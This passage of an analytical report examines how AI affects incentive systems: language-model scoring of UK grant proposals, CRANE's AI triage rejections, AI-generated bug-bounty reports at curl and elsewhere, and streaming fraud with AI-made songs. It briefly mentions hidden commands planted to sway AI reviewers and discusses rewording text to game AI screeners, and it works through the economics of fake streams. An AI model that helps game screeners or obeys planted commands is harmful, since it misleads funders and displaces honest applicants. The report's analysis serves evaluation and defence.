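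Panels can respond to AI-polished prose by giving the writing less weight. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect them to give more weight to preliminary data, established collaborations and evidence of past delivery, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores when cover letters stopped being informative. But a track record partly reflects who got money before. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores put them just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied less often, and the study did not find that research made possible by the first grant explained the advantage. Panels that rely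 more on track record may therefore reward applicants for past luck.

### How well language models score grants

Rejected proposals and their scores are usually confidential, so outsiders have rarely been able to test a model on them. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, got access to 2,267 applications made in 2023 to two of UKRI's research councils, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They had to work inside a secure system with no internet connection, which ruled out commercial models, so they used six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They gave the models only the vision and approach sections of each application.

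The best was Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. It scored each application ten times, with the prompt worded differently each time, and the team averaged the results. They measured agreement by *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two assessors put the proposals in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. UKRI first sends a proposal to specialist reviewers and then to a panel that compares the shortlisted ones, so there were two groups of experts to compare with:

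| Average rank correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Between two individual experts | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Between the model and one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Between the model and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |

If the reviewers' average is right, someone who used the model to pick the better of two proposals would choose correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Panel members agree with each other more than reviewers do, probably in part because they see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

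The model comes fairly close to matching a single reviewer, mainly because single reviewers aren't very reliable. If every reviewer's score reflects the same underlying quality plus an independent error, the correlations imply that one reviewer's score correlates with quality at about 0.49, the model's at just under 0.4, and the average of three reviewers' scores at about 0.7. Extra reviewers help because their errors partly cancel. The model's score is already an average of ten runs, so much of its remaining error is probably systematic, meaning some features of a text reliably raise the score even though reviewers don't care about them.

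Applicants can't learn anything from random error, but they can game a model by learning which features it rewards. An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), suggests that different models reward some of the same features. It had several models score Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' average. The highest correlation with the experts, 0.33, came from a model that read only the title and summary. If funders relied on summaries for that reason, applicants would need to polish only a few hundred words.

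Models also bunch their scores together. In one of the EPSRC calls, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve and rewording an average proposal raises its score by 0.3 points, the proposal moves from the middle of Gemma's ranking to about the top 15%. The same increase in the reviewers' scores would only move it into the top 36%.

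The 2023 applicants had no reason to write for a language model, so these correlations come from proposals that weren't written to fool one. Goodhart's law suggests that the correlations would fall once applicants knew a model was scoring their proposals, and Thelwall and colleagues warn that people may start writing proposals for AI instead of experts.

On the other hand, all six models were small and far behind the best of late 2026. They also lacked the sections on the team, budget and ethics that human reviewers could read, so the study underestimates what AI can do with a full application. Thelwall and colleagues cite research on proposals for a physics facility in which correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. A stronger model may also be harder to fool with a hidden command, as GPT-5.4 was when it reviewed papers, but an applicant could still find out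 what kind of visible text it rates highly.

### CRANE's rejected half

In June 2026 CRANE, an EPSRC-funded British network of cybersecurity researchers, invited its members to apply for funding for small pilot projects. The fund held up to about £580,000, with a limit of £50,000 per project, according to the call document (CRANE, 2026). That is enough for 11 projects of the largest size. Each member could lead only one proposal and had to register an expression of interest first, so mass submission was hardly possible.

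CRANE then used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before anyone had read them. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that academics were dismayed. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing every application again.

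The call document had said in a single sentence that CRANE might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that a person would read their proposal. If software rejects a proposal that nobody has read, no reviewer can be held accountable, and the panel can rank only the proposals that the software passes. The call's topics included ways to avoid *automation bias*, which is trusting a machine's output too readily, and to keep "meaningful human control".

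The best argument for CRANE's approach is that careful review is expensive relative to the size of a small grant. Suppose ten people apply for every award, and two reviewers each spend an hour on each proposal at £60 an hour. Reviewing then costs £1,200 per award, which is 2.4% of a £50,000 grant but 12% of a £10,000 one. Thelwall and colleagues think AI-only decisions might be acceptable in exceptional cases, such as small grants.

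But a tool has to be very accurate to reject half of the entries without losing many of the best ones. Gemma 3's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' averages. If a tool with that correlation cut the bottom half, it would remove about 31% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. Rejecting half at random would remove 50%. If the same tool cut only the bottom tenth, it would remove between 3% and 4% of those top proposals. CRANE's tool may have been much more accurate than Gemma 3, but with any imperfect tool the losses grow quickly with the size of the cut.

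A fixed cut also shifts the harm from gaming onto honest applicants. Half of the proposals must go, so a weak one that fools the software displaces an honest one. Reviewers can still turn down the weak proposal, but they never see the one it displaced. Cybersecurity researchers would be unusually good at attacking a screening model, and the call document disclosed that one might be used on their proposals.

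The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI at a similar stage but gives it less power. Three algorithms trained on successful past applications identify biomedical proposals with little chance of winning. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer, who work for the foundation, describe a pilot in which the software suggested removals to a human overseer. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals and two human reviewers reinstated 46 of them. The other 76 were rejected, and 34 of the 638 that went on to specialist review got funding.

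The people who checked the tool's flags disagreed with 38% of them. Without that check, the foundation would have turned away 46 more applicants who its own reviewers thought deserved a proper look. The tool saved only a modest amount of reading, since specialists still had to read 89% of the proposals. If the 76 rejected proposals had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won, so even a small cut is harmless only if the tool and the checkers are good at spotting proposals that have no chance.

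If a screener trained on past winners scores proposals by how closely they resemble those winners, and applicants use AI agents that learn from similar proposals, both push towards the kinds of projects that have already been funded. The screener then gives an unusual idea a low score because it differs from past winners, even though that difference might make it worth funding.

### UKRI's eight measures

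In July 2026 UKRI promised to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031 and to decide on researcher-initiated proposals within 90 days (Times Higher Education, *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, 2026). In September it announced eight measures, to begin in October. They address the number of applications, the load on reviewers, and authenticity, meaning whether applicants have the understanding and ability that their text suggests.

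| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Limiting demand for calls likely to attract many applications | Number of entries |
| Larger and longer awards for government priorities | Number of entries |
| More *distributed peer review*, in which applicants review each other's proposals | Reviewer load |
| A trial of triage and early rejection by UKRI staff | Reviewer load |
| AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications | Reviewer load |
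| Interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards | Authenticity |
| Freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess a call | Depends on the method they choose |
| A trial of weighted scoring on several criteria | None of the three, since it aims to fit awards to the goals of a call |

Larger awards reduce the number of competitions, but as Salmon points out, they also raise the stakes of each application. Suppose UKRI divides £12 million among four calls, and 100 teams apply to each. Reviewers face 400 applications, which bring in an average of £30,000 each. If all the money goes into one call with 100 applicants, reviewers have a quarter of the work and the average application brings in £120,000. A trick that raises a team's expected funding by a tenth is worth £3,000 in the first case and £12,000 in the second.

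Limits on applications have the same side effect whenever the budget stays fixed, because the same money is spread over fewer applications. The share of applications that involve gaming could then rise even as the number of attacks falls. The limits may still be worthwhile for UKRI, because 100 applications are easier to check carefully than 400. But larger awards have other drawbacks. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, said at an event in November that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

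UKRI has been more cautious with AI than the network it helps to fund. Its staff handle early rejections, and its AI trial will compare a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI is also funding outside research. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a project to test models in four roles, including screening out weak proposals and serving as a third reviewer.

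A retrospective trial can't harm any applicant, and it can measure accuracy on proposals that weren't written for a model, but it provides little evidence of how the screener would perform once applicants start writing for it. UKRI could learn more by having a second model rewrite a sample of old proposals to raise their scores, without changing the research, and then measuring how far they rise in the ranking. If rewritten weak proposals easily outrank strong ones, good agreement with past decisions would be a poor reason to use the screener.

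Only the in-person checks directly test authenticity. An interviewer can ask why the applicant chose one method over another, or what they would do if the first experiment failed, and someone who has barely read their own proposal will struggle to answer. Interviews take up experts' time, so UKRI plans them only for higher-risk awards. For other awards, it relies mostly on the threat of punishment. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, a researcher found to have committed misconduct with AI can lose the application, be removed from a funded project or be barred from applying again, even permanently.

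That penalty is much heavier than the rejection a job applicant risks by using hidden text, but it applies only to proven misconduct. Someone who submits a fluent plan without fully understanding it may have broken no rule, and an interview is the most likely way to reveal that lack of understanding.

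## Bug bounties and machine-written reports

A grant panel judges work that nobody has done yet. A security flaw in existing software is either there or not, and somebody can check. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find such flaws and report them privately. The software's owner, called the vendor, decides which products count and how much to pay. Many vendors run their programmes through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which takes in the reports, handles payment and sets rules on who may take part. A report usually goes through five steps:

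1. A researcher describes the flaw and, ideally, attaches a *proof of concept*, meaning a program or list of steps that triggers it.
2. The platform or the vendor does *triage*, setting aside duplicates and reports that are plainly wrong or outside the programme's scope.
3. Engineers try to reproduce the flaw and work out what an attacker could do with it.
4. They rate its severity, often as low, medium, high or critical.
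5. The researcher gets the payment for that rating, normally only if nobody reported the flaw first.

Bug bounties pay only after somebody has confirmed the flaw, a check that résumé screeners lack, so a worthless report should almost never earn anything. But the vendor has to use skilled people's time to check a report, whether or not the flaw is real.

### Cheap to send, slow to refute

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 that the top prize was "the pipe dream" and "that's why every report is labeled critical" (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of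 AI*). A reporter who exaggerates a flaw's severity earns up to $9,500 more if the team agrees with the rating, and still gets the payment for the correct rating if it doesn't.

Reporters overstate severity for reasons besides money. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic, which earns no bounty, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five, all as low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity flaw, which explains part of the gap between suspected and accepted vulnerabilities. Still, a person who forwards a model's assessment unchanged will tend to overstate the danger unintentionally. Reporters also want credit for a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Months after curl stopped paying bounties, Stenberg wrote that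 it was basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that checking a report takes three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The sender may need only a few minutes with a chatbot to write it. curl's confirmed reports earned about $1,150 on average, so even a 1% chance of success was worth more than $11.

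Maintainers use the term *AI slop* for fluent machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included fake debugger output that named a nonexistent function. Many people who sent such reports seemed to believe they were helping. This is closer to mass submission than to fraud, and a penalty for lying does little to deter people who believe their reports are true.

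### How curl's bounty went wrong

By January 2024, curl had received 415 reports under the bounty. It had confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 77 as ordinary bugs. By April 2025, the totals were 520 reports and 78 vulnerabilities, according to a post by Stenberg under the name bagder. The confirmation rate for reports received between those dates was therefore still 13%. The team had marked only 11 of the 520 as AI slop.

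In the first half of 2025, about two reports arrived each week, and only about 5% were genuine. That is roughly three vulnerabilities in 50-odd reports, too few for a precise rate, but Stenberg put the rate for all of 2025 below 5%. When 15% of reports are genuine, the team handles between five and six unconfirmed reports for each vulnerability it finds, compared with 19 when 5% are genuine. Even if each unconfirmed report takes only 1.5 hours, the time spent on them rises from about 8.5 to 28.5 hours per vulnerability.

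Recognisable slop explains little of this decline. It made up about 20% of the reports, and excluding it would have raised the confirmation rate to only about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also suggested that researchers might already have found the easy bugs, which would have lowered the rate even without AI.

The team tried several remedies before it gave up the payments:

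- From May 2025 a form required reporters to declare any use of AI. According to Brockmeier, the honest answers dried up after three or four reports.
- The team banned senders of slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, which means little to somebody who has no reputation yet.
- Public ridicule worked to some degree, but not well enough.

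Stenberg also rejected the idea of charging a fee for each report, partly because handling money across borders is a burden. (The section on rules on entry, checking and payment covers fees and deposits.) When payments stopped on 31 January 2026, the bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

### After the payments stopped

curl's case is only a rough test of what a payout does. On the day it removed the payout, the project also changed where people send reports, and it did so again several times during the year.

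| Period | Reward | Where reports went | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2026 | Up to $10,000 | HackerOne | Roughly 15% confirmed before 2025, under 5% in 2025 |
| February 2026 | None | GitHub, privately | Reports fell off sharply |
| March to June | None | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed by April |
| July | None | Closed | The team handled no reports |
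| August to 25 October | None | HackerOne | One release fixed 22 vulnerabilities |
| From 26 October | None | Public GitHub issues, except for high and critical flaws | 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by November |

In February, curl accepted reports through GitHub, although Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes the month as a hiatus. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", but later that month wrote that the flow of reports had largely dried up, perhaps partly because senders had not yet found the new address. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's system lacked features it needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports.

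The reports then came back in greater numbers and were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that almost all of them involved AI. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities had also tripled, so there were about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. Another 43% or so of the reports described ordinary bugs, so nearly six in ten identified something real, compared with about a third in the bounty's first five years.

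### How much was due to the money?

The number of reports doubled after the bounty ended, though it should have fallen if the bounty was what drew people to report. It might have risen even more if the bounty had continued, but nobody can observe that.

The quality of AI-assisted reports had also started to improve while curl was still paying. In May 2025, Stenberg said the project had not seen one valid report made with AI help, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted. By mid-December, AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication (Stenberg, 2025, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*). Two of the 15 reports (13%) that arrived in that week and the one ending on 27 December proved genuine, though two weeks are far too few to establish a trend.

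When Stenberg asked on Mastodon in April, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed that they were also getting more and better reports. These projects did not all end a bounty in February, so better AI tools are the likely common cause. The poll was informal, and people who recognised the trend had more reason to answer.

But better tools did not eliminate slop reports everywhere. In March 2026, the month they vanished at curl, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from conventional research. Google was still paying for flaws in its open-source software in October, when it complained that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. This contrast is the best evidence that money keeps worthless reports coming, but it is not strong, because Google and Bugcrowd's customers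 differ from curl in many other ways.

Paying bounties is not enough to cause a flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, over the four quarters before curl's bounty ended. The other programmes' report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply, and Stenberg could not say why. Reports can also surge without a bounty. At Stenberg's February talk, somebody from a project that had never offered one said its reports had risen by 600%.

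Better tools probably explain most of the rise in valid reports. Ending the payments probably explains some of the fall in worthless ones, but the curl data can't show how much. The project removed only the cash incentive, and a reporter can still put a curl CVE on a résumé. HackerOne could learn more by extending its comparison through 2026 and tracking the share of slop both in programmes that stopped paying and in those that didn't.

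### Programmes that kept paying

In March 2026, after a surge of reports that included invented flaws, Google began to require stronger proof, such as reproducing the flaw in its automated testing service (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). Just over six months later, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, though it still accepts supply-chain reports. The open-source bounty programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, and Google plans to announce a new format in early 2027 (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Google is directing researchers to its other bounties, which remain open, so some of the worthless reports may go to those programmes instead.

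GitHub kept its bounty, but in May it began to require a working proof of concept and replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings. It welcomes AI-assisted reports if the researcher has verified them (GitHub). From 27 July it also cut public payouts by at least half at every severity level, and the payout for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000 (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). Researchers with a good record can join an invitation-only tier that pays from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one (GitHub, 2026).

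The lower payout alone would not stop somebody who can write reports with almost no effort, since even a tiny chance of $10,000 makes that effort worthwhile. The proof requirement should do more, because it makes each attempt harder, but AI is making proofs easier to write too. Stenberg wrote in autumn 2026 that a good proof of concept, once a hard part of the job, now takes a prompt or two. *Copilot or Culprit* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated programs for reproducing a bug, compared with 5.1% of other such programs. A proof is therefore still useful evidence, but somebody has to run it to check that it works.

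Strict rules can also turn away good reports. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a case in which the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no bounty, because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have required a real attack. Their model adds such rules to a race between researchers and criminals to find the same flaws. The rules burden only the researchers, since criminals don't file reports. The vendor saves on triage but suffers more break-ins, so it gains only if its triage burden is above a threshold, which is higher for vendors that would lose more from a break-in.

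In the model's calibrated examples, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the extra rules, because it can cut the number of reports by paying less. This assumes researchers respond to the size of the bounty, but the paper also cites an estimate that they respond only weakly. The section on how attack volume grows with the payout covers that estimate.

Bugcrowd traced some of its flood of reports to security firms that were apparently training AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from many accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their models which findings count as valid. Changing bounty prices would not remove this motive, because even a rejection was useful to the firms. Bugcrowd's response included permanent bans for "submission farming" and identity checks for accounts with ten or more invalid reports.

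### AI on the receiving end

Platforms now use AI for triage as well. HackerOne has introduced "agentic validation", in which AI agents help customers process large numbers of machine-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against dismissing AI-written reports outright, because their quality had recently risen. The company sells the tool, so it benefits if customers believe they need help sorting these reports.

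AI scans of curl give some idea of what such a tool can do, because a scanner has to make the same judgements. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, called another an ordinary bug and rejected three as behaviour that curl already documents (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Together with the 45 findings from November, that makes 50 claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted six and classed another 37 as ordinary bugs.

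When the models reported a security problem, the code usually did have a bug, but the bug usually wasn't a security problem. If triage tools have the same weakness, they should be good at catching invented flaws, because running a program that is supposed to crash curl shows whether it does. They would be much less reliable at judging severity, which depends on how people use the software and determines the size of the payment.

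Fast automatic verdicts could also worsen the problem Bugcrowd found. Someone training a model on triage decisions learns more from a system that returns them in minutes than from one that takes a week, much as the software agents in the search experiments improved by practising against a ranker.

### When the reports are real

Filters and penalties help against worthless reports, but by spring 2026 curl's main problem was the number of good ones. The team was receiving more than one report a day. At the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours each, that means at least 10 hours of work a week for the team, and possibly more than 80. A valid report also takes longer than a false one, because somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg said in 2025 that some team members might have only three hours a week for curl.

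Valid reports also strain the budget for rewards. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years. Even at the $500 minimum, paying for all of them would have cost about $40,000, compared with an average of about $15,000 a year while the bounty ran. The bill would have been smaller if curl didn't pay for scans it had invited.

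curl might have lost its funding anyway. Its rewards had for years come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund backed by software companies that has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. The fund has since paused new submissions, because AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. That split made sense when flaws were hard to find, but it is hard to defend when maintainers already have more than they can repair.

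curl has tried to reduce the work each report creates. Since 26 October people have had to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, a risk the team accepts because they do limited harm. It can't ignore low-severity flaws altogether, since researchers can appeal and get a CVE from somebody else.

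The team's most drastic measure was to accept no vulnerability reports in July except through paid support contracts. By October it had a new high-severity flaw to fix, one of the 22 in that month's release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg nonetheless called the July break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Nobody bought a support contract because of it, which he took as a sign that the companies relying on curl weren't worried.

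## Platforms that pay by the view or the stream

Streaming services and social platforms pay by formula, unlike bug bounties, which pay for confirmed flaws. Software counts plays or views, and the platform pays according to the count without anyone deciding whether a particular song or video deserved the money. A fraudster can therefore make money from fake plays or views without any real customers, whereas a high search rank earns nothing until visitors buy something or click an advertisement.

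Most music services use a *shared pool*. The service sets aside a percentage of its revenue each month and divides it in proportion to streams:

**artist's payment = pool × (artist's streams ÷ all streams)**

Streaming services divide a pool of money by the number of streams instead of paying a fixed price for each one. If the pool is $4 million and listeners play a billion songs in a month, each stream is worth $0.004. Someone who adds 10 million fake streams that month collects about $39,600, and everybody else's payment falls by about 1%. The service pays out the same total and even gains a little, because fake subscribers pay fees too. Other musicians bear the loss because the pool is finite, as WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out.

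### What a fake listener earns

If a stream pays $0.004, an account that costs $11 a month breaks even at 2,750 streams. Spotify counts a stream after 30 seconds, so software that skipped to the next song at that point would break even in about 23 hours and make a profit for the rest of the month.

A real subscriber who listens to three-minute songs for two hours a day plays about 1,200 a month, worth $4.80 to the artists. Because payments come from a shared pool, heavy listeners can direct more money to artists than they pay in, which leaves less for the artists that light listeners prefer. A fake account can direct the most money of all because it can play songs around the clock.

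### The Michael Smith case

In October 2017 Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, emailed himself an estimate of what he could earn from streaming. He had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, or one every 2 minutes 16 seconds around the clock. At an estimated half a cent per stream, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. The email is part of the evidence in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice indictment that charged him with fraud.

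Smith later had as many as 10,000 accounts at a time, registered under invented names and mostly on family plans. A six-person plan at $17 costs $2.83 a person, which lowers the break-even point to about 710 streams. At Smith's rate, an account played that many in little more than a day.

Smith could get accounts more easily than songs. His own catalogue was small, and a few songs with millions of plays each would have looked suspicious. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. By then the chief executive of an AI music company had agreed to provide him with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of songs under randomly generated titles and artist names. AI supplied enough songs to hide the fake streams, which ordinary software generated.

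Michael Smith needed many songs to hide his bot streams. According to the indictment, a billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would leave each with only a couple of plays, but a billion streams over 50,000 songs is 20,000 plays each. Anyone who added up the plays could also see the total. In April 2023 Smith's tracks drew 80.9 million streams from family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Those figures exclude all other plans, so they don't mean that Smith had the larger audience, but they do suggest that a service could have caught him by counting plays per owner and per type of plan instead of per song.

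In March 2018 a distributor (a firm that places independent music on streaming services and passes on the royalties) warned Smith that one song showed signs of abuse, and in October it said it planned to remove his releases. That month he told his partners they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In 2019 a streaming platform withheld money from him. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects some of songwriters' US royalties, stopped paying him, and his representatives told the collective that a human had written the music.

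Novaknown concludes that the streaming services kept paying until prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024. One platform did withhold money in 2019, but none of the warnings ended the scheme. Smith used at least three distributors and several services, and each probably saw only its own part. The usual penalty, losing some releases, also meant little to Smith because he could order another 10,000 songs.

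According to the indictment, the proceeds exceeded $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to return about $8 million. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. Cowen (2026), in *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison After Using Bots*, adds that two years of supervised release will follow.

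Smith took the $8 million from a shared pool, which spread the loss over everyone whose music people played in those seven years. His lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter, and each musician's loss was indeed tiny. That is a reason to worry about this kind of fraud, because no victim loses enough to notice or to sue. Prosecution therefore matters more here than in hiring, but it is rare. Cooke calls Smith's conviction the first of its kind in the United States, and industry groups told the court that fraudsters see little legal risk.

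An earlier case in Denmark involved a much cruder scheme. The defendant had 69 streaming accounts and played 244 tracks 5.5 million times in one week, according to Hypebot (2024). That is about 22,500 plays per track. If all 69 accounts took part equally, each started a new stream about every eight seconds, day and night, which no human listener could do. A court sentenced him to 18 months in March 2024. An appeal court found more extensive fraud and raised the sentence to 24 months in February 2025, Music Business Worldwide reported.

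### Deezer's count of AI-made music

Smith had to find a business partner to get AI songs in bulk. Anyone can now make them with a consumer app, and the French streaming service Deezer has published figures on how many it receives. Deezer uses its own detection software and counts only fully AI-generated tracks. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Date | AI-made tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
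|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

In July 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*), and by October there were close to 90,000 a day, according to 송 (2026), in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*. The number of other uploads hardly changed until at least April, so the AI tracks added to them rather than replacing them, as one would expect if making a track had become far cheaper. Some of those other uploads may be AI music that the detector missed.

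AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue (Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*). This doesn't mean that 85% of AI tracks or their uploaders are fraudulent, because one operator on Smith's scale could account for a large part of the streams.

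By these numbers, most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI music. If AI tracks get 1–3% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, fake plays of AI tracks make up 0.9–2.6% of all streams. Total fraud is 8% of streams, so AI tracks account for roughly a tenth to a third of it. The rest is fake plays of other music, perhaps by musicians who want to look popular as well as by people after royalties.

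Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations probably raises the 85% figure. The policy has covered more than 42 million tracks, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks lose many of the real listeners they might have had, but fake accounts play whatever their owner chooses. Real listeners do still come across AI music, and 57% of people have some in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

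Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, but the uploads keep growing. One reason may be that uploaders usually send the same track to many services, so a strict rule at one service barely changes what the track might earn. Some fraud presumably also gets past the detector, and Deezer's figures can't measure how much.

### Dividing each subscriber's fee separately

Under a *per-subscriber* rule, which the industry calls user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played, so payouts from an account can never exceed its fee. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists this way since 2021.

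The table compares the monthly profit from one fake account under the two rules. It assumes Smith's 636 streams a day for 30 days, $0.004 a stream in the shared pool, and a service that passes on 70% of each fee. The $1 price for a stolen login is invented.

| Type of account | Cost to the fraudster | Profit, shared pool | Profit, per-subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual plan | $11.00 | $65 | −$3.30 |
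| Place in a family plan | $2.83 | $73 | −$0.85 |
| Stolen login of an $11 subscriber | $1.00 | $75 | up to $6.70 |

Under the per-subscriber rule, the fraudster loses money on every account they pay for, however many songs it plays. The rule works without anyone having to detect fraud, a large advantage over the warnings that Smith argued his way past.

The rule doesn't stop fraud with stolen accounts, because somebody else pays the fee, but it cuts the profit from each account by more than 90%, so a thief would need about 11 times as many to earn the same amount. Accounts bought with stolen cards work the same way until the card's owner notices. Free accounts pay no fee, but the advertisements they play bring in money, and a fake listener can collect a share of it at the advertisers' expense. The rule also doesn't stop musicians from buying fake plays to climb a chart or impress a record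 label, since they can treat the lost fee as a marketing cost.

The rule also makes some streams far more valuable. A subscriber who plays only ten songs in a month gives each of them 77 cents, nearly 200 times the shared-pool rate. Spammers therefore have more reason to trick such a person into one play, for example with a song that imitates a famous artist's name. The law firm Venable (2026) lists impersonation and misleading artist pages among the tactics spammers already use.

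The change would affect honest artists less than its supporters often hope. In 2021, France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, published a simulation based on listening data from Deezer and Spotify. The ten most-streamed artists would have lost about 17% of their royalties, while artists outside the top 10,000 would have gained about 5% on average, or a few euros a year at most. Classical music would have gained and rap would have lost, because rap fans tend to play more songs. The simulation recalculated royalties from past listening, so it couldn't show how artists or fraudsters would have reacted to the new rule.

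A service could get much of the protection more simply by capping how many streams count from each account. With a cap of 1,000 a month, a fake individual account would earn at most $4 from the shared pool and lose at least $7. A fake account on a family plan could still make a profit of a little over $1, so those accounts would need a lower cap. But someone who listens for two hours a day plays about 1,200 songs a month, so even with a cap of 1,000, the last 200 would earn the artists nothing.

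### Minimum streams and fines on distributors

Spotify has kept the shared pool, but since early 2024 a track's recording has earned money only if the track had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. Spotify said that tracks below this threshold had been earning an average of three cents a month, and that their combined earnings, about $40 million a year, would go to the tracks above it.

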